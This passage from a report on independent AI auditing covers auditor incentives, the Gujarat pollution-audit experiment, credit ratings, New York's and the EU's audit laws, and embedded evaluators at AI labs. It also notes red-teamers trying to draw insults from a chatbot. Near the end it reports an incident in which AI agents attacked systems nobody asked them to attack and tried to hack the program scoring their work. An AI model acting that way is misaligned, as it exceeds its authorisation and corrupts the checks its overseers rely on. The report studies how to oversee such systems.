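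Auditors would still have to decide which differences are unfair. The shop's assistant should answer a diabetic differently from a healthy customer, but a surname is a poor reason to give one diabetic a clearer warning than another. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend that affected communities help choose realistic clues and interpret the results. Software can compare hundreds of answers, more than any single user sees.

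### The strain on human reviewers

Kim and colleagues measured participants' state of mind before and after the attacks. Distress rose sharply, with an average increase slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes (d = 1.08). Negative feelings rose almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against them and thought less well of their group's standing, although their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

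A successful attack could be painful. Several participants took a convincing insult as evidence of what other people secretly thought, and one said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". When an attack failed, some found the chatbot's refusal comforting, but a participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make a machine call him inferior. Many participants were also proud of the work, and 14 of the 20 wanted more than 45 minutes.

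The researchers took considerable precautions:

- They screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, excluded seven people and gave them information about counselling.
- They warned participants about the content and let them stop at any time without losing their payment of $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.
- Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the session.
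- Participants had a break with a guided breathing exercise, then a debriefing and access to free counselling for a week.

Nobody reported lasting distress. Since everyone received the same protective measures, the study can't show which ones helped, or whether any did. It also had no group that only read harmful answers, so it can't separate the effect of reading them from the effect of inventing the prompts.

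Guaranteed payment probably matters, because a bonus for each successful attack would encourage people to continue after they wanted to stop. Screening is a harder tradeoff, because it protects the people likely to suffer most but may exclude those with the most relevant experience. Deng and colleagues avoided the problem at an early stage by recruiting students instead of marginalised communities, but learned less about what those communities would find.

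Software that suggests attacks could spare people from having to invent them, though they would still have to read the harmful suggestions to choose among them. Park and colleagues name the burden of inventing harmful content as one of the main limits on user-engaged auditing, but they designed their tool to widen coverage and did not measure its effect on auditors' wellbeing.

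## How payment and appointment affect what auditors report

The students and invited experts in these studies had little to lose by reporting a failure. Under the auditee-pays model, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the next contract by reporting one. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to play down a fault, despite having the best evidence of it.

### A simple model of the temptation

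Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a large developer's model and sees an even chance that reporting it will cost $2 million in future fees. Honesty then costs the auditor $1 million on average. The alternative is a false clean report, which carries a penalty if it comes to light. The penalty outweighs the lost fees only if

q × D > p × F

Here q is the chance of exposure, D the penalty, p the chance of losing the fees and F their value. If p is 0.5, F is $2 million and 5% of false reports come to light, D must exceed (0.5 × $2 million) / 0.05, or $20 million. A small audit firm would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so increasing the fine beyond what it can pay might not deter it any further. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would lower the necessary penalty to $5 million.

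If a regulator appoints the auditor instead, and the developer has no influence over later appointments, p falls to zero. An adverse report then costs the auditor nothing, and even a small penalty for a false report is enough to make honesty more profitable. The auditor may still skip work. An auditor on a flat fee who skips $200,000 worth of testing keeps the money, and if the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty must exceed $4 million to make this unprofitable. The developer could also offer a bribe.

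The model leaves out reputation. Some clients want a report that others will believe and may pay more for a strict auditor, so auditors would lose less by being honest. The model also assumes that auditors know when their reports are false. Brundage and colleagues warn of unconscious bias towards the client. Penalties would do little about that, because an auditor who has come to believe that a line about doctors excuses the capsule answer doesn't expect to be caught lying.

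### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the most direct evidence, from a two-year experiment on factories run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had had to hire and pay a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings.

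The sample consisted of all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that fell under this part of the scheme. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
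| Checks on readings | Very few | Repeat measurements for a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Technicians from independent engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or back-checks, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. Near the end of that year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old system so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

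Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of compliant readings by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about five under the new one.

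Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Honesty in this market therefore depended heavily on the terms of the job, and the difference was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut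 off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its responses to readings under one and a half times the limit.

The reforms came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, relative to the trend at the other plants. That suggests the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay and still report inaccurately. Auditors who were checked but still needed the plants' business would gain from a reputation for leniency. And if auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fee would not have covered the cost of taking the measurements.

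The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat expanded the scheme in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor the regulator can influence the choice. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of audit reports since the expansion. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed cost. Payment by the auditee may therefore do little harm if the auditee controls neither the fee nor the choice of auditor.

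### Checking auditors without a meter

An AI auditor's verdict on the capsule answer is harder to check than a pollution measurement, which a technician can repeat to compare the two numbers. A second reviewer may disagree in good faith, as trained raters often do, so a penalty for disagreement would also fall on honest auditors. If checkers wrongly contradict an honest adverse report with probability r, the condition in the model becomes (q − r) × D > p × F. With r at 3% and the other figures unchanged, the necessary penalty rises from $20 million to $50 million, and if r equals q, no penalty is large enough.

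Other parts of an AI audit are easier to check than factory emissions, which change from day to day, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A checker could rerun the same probes on it, recount the failures and search the transcripts for any that the report omitted. This would catch auditors who skipped tests or left out results, as many in Gujarat seem to have done. A bonus could reasonably depend on these checks, but a bonus for agreeing with the checker about harm would encourage auditors to guess the checker's opinion. Checkers could also measure how well auditors detect faults by giving them models with planted faults, provided the auditors can't tell these from ordinary assignments.

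Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier models, in a small number of organisations that often specialise in one kind of risk. If only two or three candidates were qualified for an assignment, every developer would know each of them well. New auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a long time.

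The most important difference may be that Gujarat's plants had to admit auditors, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model. In the incentive model, losing that access has the same effect as losing fees, even for a publicly funded evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute.

### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have worked under a version of the auditee-pays model for half a century. They grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, and investors rely on the grades. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issue bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P had been stricter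 than Moody's, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers. Its ratings rose by a fifth of a category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* raises the possibility that a contract with the issuer gives the rating agency better private information, which is an argument for letting issuers pay. But better information helps investors only if the agency acts on it, and S&P often did not before the 2008 financial crisis. AI auditors face a similar tradeoff, since those who work under contract usually see more.

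The Justice Department's *Annex 1*, a statement of facts that S&P accepted as part of a settlement, reports that S&P's monitoring staff proposed in February 2007 to issue public warnings about parts of some 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included staff who rated new deals issued warnings on only 11. Colleagues recalled the head of monitoring regularly complaining that executives were blocking downgrades for fear of losing business. In July, S&P announced warnings on 612 classes of mortgage securities at once.

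S&P also slowed the release of a stricter rating model in 2005, after an investment bank said S&P would lose business over it. An AI auditor could similarly give in to a client by raising the cutoff at which an answer counts as harmful, without falsifying any scores.

S&P paid $1.375 billion in the 2015 settlement, according to the Justice Department. The settlement may not have changed the incentives much. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. When a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, agencies were 26% less likely to make it in a given quarter. This effect was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and the researchers found no sign that it weakened after the agencies' settlements with the government. A fine imposed eight years after the conduct, if at all, probably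 does little to offset the incentive created by fees collected every year.

Selling other services to the same client can add to the pressure. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* reports that Indian companies received higher ratings from agencies that also sold them other services than from agencies that did not. Those companies also defaulted more often, so better finances do not explain the higher ratings. An AI evaluator that sells a developer advice on safeguards and then audits those safeguards would have a similar conflict.

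A 2010 US law told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which an independent body would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities. The SEC had to adopt that system unless it found a better one, according to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman. GlobalCapital's *SEC fine no panacea for ratings risk* later reported that the proposals "went nowhere". In June 2023, the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* said that issuers still paid for ratings and that new rules on this conflict of interest were only on the agenda. It is easier to assign auditors before an industry is used to choosing its own.

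### Who could choose and pay AI auditors

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors partly by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade. The highest grade requires that someone other than the auditee appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall short of the highest grade because the auditee pays for them. Evaluators of frontier models also receive philanthropic money, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls this money unpredictable and insufficient.

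Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. No assessor would then depend on pleasing a single developer, but the fund itself might. If five developers contributed equally and one withdrew after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes this weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. A separate trust pays for the board, but the trust periodically needs more money from Meta.

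A compulsory levy would stop companies from threatening to leave. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a much larger auditing field. Someone would still have to choose the auditors, and if an industry body ran the levy, that choice could fall to the companies' representatives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends separating funders from those who review projects, and cites HEI, an American research institute that takes both public and industry money.

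Insurers are attractive payers because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. If an insurer covered the shop for claims by injured customers, it would want to know about the capsule answer before setting a premium. But it would care only about losses it might have to pay, which may exclude a catastrophe beyond the policy's limit or a stereotype for which nobody can sue. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance to handle well, and that insurers' incentives depend on clear liability laws. Credit ratings also give reason for caution about any new payer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings can lean towards what investors want when investors pay.

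Public appointment comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at a set fee paid by the developer, and have another body check a sample of their work. Governments have interests too, especially when they buy the systems or want a national company to succeed, so assigning auditors at random would be safer than letting an official choose. In their appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues say insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, but they recommend no model because evidence on the alternatives is limited. That caution is fair on the question of who pays, but the results from Gujarat are fairly strong grounds for taking the choice of auditor away from the auditee and for checking the auditor's work.

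None of these arrangements prevents an auditor from sharing the auditee's technical blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to miss what that system misses, whoever pays for it.

### Fixed terms and cooling-off periods

A fixed term can be either guaranteed or a maximum. A guaranteed term, such as three years without the possibility of dismissal, protects an auditor who reports bad news in the first year. A maximum term forces a change of auditor before the auditor becomes too close to the company. Koivula and Tlaie favour such rotation. Gujarat's old system had a three-year maximum, but false reports were still common because an auditor who left one plant needed a reputation for leniency to win work at the next. In a field with only a few large developers, rotation without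 independent appointment would probably have the same weakness.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from jobs rather than fees. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now, and one who left the developer last year may be judging former colleagues' work or their own. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods in both directions, in addition to any legal conflict-of-interest rules. Long waits would make it harder to recruit auditors in such a small field. Some people would never become auditors if they could not join a developer for two years afterward, and developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. A shorter ban that covered only companies the person had audited would deter fewer people, but evaluators could still hope for a later job at those companies and might still become friends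 with the staff they work beside.

### Experts who own shares

Many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one, and AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may hold these shares, particularly since former employees usually can't sell them for some time. They give no figures on how common this is.

The conflict created by owning shares in a developer can be large compared with an auditor's pay. An expert who holds $1.5 million of the developer's shares would lose $60,000 by issuing an honest adverse report that lowered the share price by 4%. Funding audits through a levy or having a public body appoint the auditor would not change this loss, because it comes from the shares and not the audit contract. An auditor who holds shares in a competitor could instead gain from an adverse report.

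Selling the shares is the cleanest solution where it is possible. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) should eventually make that easier for its former staff. Shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell, and excluding everyone who holds them could leave an audit team without anyone who has trained a large model.

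Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Readers can then discount a favourable report, but they can't know by how much, and the auditor's incentive stays the same. An audit team could instead limit the role of members who own shares in the developer. A former employee with unsold shares might explain how the developer's training system works and where its records are likely to be incomplete, while colleagues without a stake choose the tests, set the cutoffs and sign the verdict. The former employee could still steer the team away from a weak spot, so someone without shares should also question the developer's current staff.

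## What happened where audits are already required by law

Two laws have required independent audits of algorithms for long enough to leave a public record. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers very large online platforms and search engines. Legislators wrote neither with generative AI in mind, but under both, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The published audits are therefore evidence of how far a legal duty makes up for that conflict of interest. Newer laws in Illinois and California have no comparable record yet.

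### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 after two delays. It forbids employers to use an automated tool that scores, ranks or filters candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

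The test is simple arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and its impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law does not require them to look at age or disability.

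US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.75 may keep using it as long as the figure is on the employer's website. The idea was that applicants could use the published figures to avoid unfair employers, and employers would then want fairer tools.

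The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the city's worked example, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids misleading figures but often leaves the smallest minorities unexamined.

### Why so few employers published an audit

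*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job-board profiles of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each. In the final count, 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

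An employer among the 95% may not have broken the law. It may have no such tool, or may have decided that the law does not apply to the one it has, and nobody outside the company can check. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count only the employers that comply. When they emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

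Employers have this discretion because the law applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other single factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one whose recruiters defer to it would need an audit. An employer can argue that it is outside the law because a person weighs the score alongside the CV. But recruiters may follow a score more closely than they realise, as people do with other machine suggestions, so a human in the loop can exempt a tool from the audit without doing much to reduce its bias.

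Critics anticipated this problem while the rules were still in draft. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reviews 46 public comments on the draft and finds that civil society groups often asked the city to drop the test of influence, while industry wanted to keep it, and the city ultimately kept it.

Some employers also had reason to withhold an audit they had paid for, and several auditors told researchers that clients had done so. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer sees a 2% chance of paying the yearly maximum, its expected fine is about $11,000.

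Selective publication would make the tools look fairer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 36 of the 40 employers with clean results publish but only 12 of the other 60 do, a quarter of the published audits will contain a low ratio, compared with 60% of all the audits. Wright and colleagues found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 in the published reports, which is consistent with selective publication but does not prove it.

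Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the contrast with the previous result probably comes from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit laid out like the city's example has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 9-in-386 chance of being low, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Someone who quotes either figure without saying whether it counts audits or ratios could therefore mislead readers about how common low ratios are.

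### The data auditors received

Auditors had little room for judgement in applying the formula but a great deal in choosing the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. The auditors' main difficulty was that the law binds employers, but the vendors that build the tools often hold the data. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get it, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population has one. Guidance on sampling was so thin, one auditor said, that "we could very easily pick rows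 that would give stellar results". This auditor would not do so, but a reader of an audit report could not tell whether another auditor had.

They also disagreed about independence. The city excludes auditors who helped build, use or distribute the tool, who work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who have a financial stake in either. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. Some sold advice on reducing bias along with the audit, while others thought giving advice disqualified them as auditors. In a few early audits, the auditor was another department of the employer, which the city's definition appears to forbid.

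Missing data could change many of the published results. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, so the auditor left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 40% of men and 36 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If the tool also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, the true rate for women would be 36/120, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If it had advanced those 20 women instead, the rate for women would be higher than the rate for men.

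Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. However, the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Employers are allowed to use test data when they have too little data from real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports were based on it. In at least one case, the auditor invented the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can't detect bias in the tool because the tool did not produce the scores.

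Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports from different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Pooling matters because employers set their own cutoffs, so a tool might advance men and women equally often at one company and unequally at another.

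### The Comptroller's check on enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test complaints to the city's hotline, and repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits.

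DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results.

Two public bodies thus reached very different counts from the same audits under the same law. The gap seems partly due to carelessness, since the department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The comparison can't show how many other employers should have published an audit, because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published one.

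The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations proactively, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Because the department waits for complaints, and the hotline loses most of them, it has little basis for believing that violations are rare.

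Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to expect a more aggressive department, with more money and staff and a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. The audits cover much more than algorithms, including how a service handles illegal content, explains its recommendations, and assesses the risks it creates for society.

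Article 37 of the act sets stricter conditions for auditors than New York does. An audit firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics. The article does not specify how a firm should prove its competence, and it lets the company choose the firm.

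According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which in accounting means high but not absolute confidence. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes draft EU rules under which auditors had to consider three risks: that a breach occurs, that the company's controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too. Accountants often multiply such risks. If a breach has a 40% chance of occurring, the company's controls miss a quarter of breaches, and the auditor misses a fifth of those, a breach goes unnoticed in 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2%, of cases. An auditor who trusts the company's controls can therefore test less and still report high confidence. But if the controls actually miss three-quarters of breaches, a breach goes unnoticed in 6% of cases.

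Large accountancy firms won most of the work. For the first round, DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists EY as the auditor of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG as TikTok's, Deloitte as LinkedIn's and FTI Consulting as X's. Holistic AI audited Wikipedia and was also among the most frequent auditors in New York. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the big firms had existing relationships with the platforms. Article 37 permits this if the firm's other work for the platform was unrelated to the audited matters.

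Auditors give opinions of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend remedies unless the opinion is positive. In KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026), the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, calls this a steady improvement. Platforms may well have improved, but auditors may also have become more lenient or interpreted the duties differently, and some platforms changed auditors.

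KPMG (2025) found that FTI's first report on X was the longest, at 350 pages, and that only the reports on X and Wikipedia's parent organisation departed from the usual structure. X then replaced FTI for the second round. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets this as an attempt to hit "the reset button". A company can have innocent reasons for changing auditors, but the freedom to do so every year keeps auditors under pressure to please the companies that pay them.

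### Whether a pass meant the same thing everywhere

The clearest evidence on how consistently auditors work concerns a narrow duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms that influencers commonly use. The auditors passed all eight on this duty, but they interpreted it differently and some checked it more rigorously than others. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the platforms complied.

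According to the same article, most of the firms come from financial and sustainability auditing, and this experience does not necessarily carry over to judging a platform. In its report on Facebook, for example, EY detailed the internal processes for preventing advertisers from targeting people by religion or ethnicity. Documents and interviews can establish that such a process exists, but finding out whether it works may require placing test advertisements and seeing who receives them.

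*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which examines the audit reports on 19 platforms and search engines, explains that long-standing doubts about platforms' own data led to calls for outside verification. The audits can settle these doubts only if readers can see how the auditors checked. Otherwise, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the platform. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* finds that auditors took different approaches to recommendation systems, and criticises the lack of information about data, metrics and methods.

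### ChatGPT comes under the act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that it has 159 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, so no audit of it under Article 37 of the DSA exists yet.

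The Commission has said the act could also cover large AI models built into a service it has already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. A social network's auditor might then have to examine its chatbot as well as its news feed. New York's law may cover a language model that scores job applicants, but probably not one that only summarises their CVs, because a summary is not a score, category, recommendation or ranking.

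### How the two laws compare

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Usually the employer, sometimes the tool's vendor | The platform |
| Criteria | A fixed formula with no pass mark | Many legal duties, some of them broad |
| Access | Whatever data the employer and vendor supply | A legal right to relevant data, premises and answers |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, with no central register | A report from the platform, which may remove confidential parts |
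| Consequences of a bad result | None under this law | The platform must act on the recommendations or justify not doing so, and the Commission may investigate |

The laws leave different decisions open. New York fixed the formula but gave auditors some choice over the data and let employers decide whether they needed an audit, so nobody can list the employers that are missing one. The EU gave auditors much better access but left them to interpret vague duties. The EU law's greatest advantage may be that the Commission publicly names the services that need an audit, 28 of them by August 2026, which makes a missing report obvious. When the second round of reports appeared in late 2025, Gjorgjiev (2026) could name the two services without one, Temu and XNXX.

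Even in the EU, an adverse audit does not lead directly to a penalty. The Commission fined X in 2025, but it bases fines on its own legal findings and uses audits as background. The audits may have helped investigators decide where to look, but the published reports can't show whether they did.

The records from New York and the EU also cannot show what would have happened without the audits. If impact ratios rise in New York, the tools may have become fairer, or employers with poor results may have stopped publishing. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. In the EU, every service above the size threshold needs an audit, so the largest platforms have no unaudited counterparts to be compared with. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by assigning factories at random.

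To learn whether audits make hiring fairer, a regulator could phase in the audit requirement, choose at random which employers go first, and collect data on all employers' hiring tools from the start.

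## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

Employers in New York and large platforms in the EU commission audits because the law requires it. Companies that train the most capable AI models have mostly admitted outsiders by choice and on their own terms. In 2025 those terms sometimes allowed only a few days of access, as when Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic went much further in autumn 2026, when it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, workspace in its offices and nearly the same access as its own employees.

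### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wrote that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face had alarmed him. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that scored their work. METR published an investigation of the incident in August.

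The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek similar terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers the evaluators key to verifying any promise to slow down, since a company is unlikely to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other companies.

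The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) and would examine both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

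Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Amodei offered evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the freedom to publish their findings. Under the offer, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Anthropic chose its own evaluators, although a few months earlier it had proposed a stricter arrangement for the whole industry. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that frontier developers engage qualified independent evaluators. The Decoder reports that the full framework would give developers six months to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also create a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient one.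 A company that volunteers before such a system exists has nobody to assign it an evaluator. Still, the Gujarat experiment supports assigning evaluators more strongly than it supports the other parts of the framework.

Amodei turned the proposal into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The outline has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the field. One of these pacing measures is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. To check that a company had waited, an evaluator would need to know when the model became usable and whether engineers had used it in the meantime. Testing the company's public products would not reveal this.

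### METR's work at Anthropic

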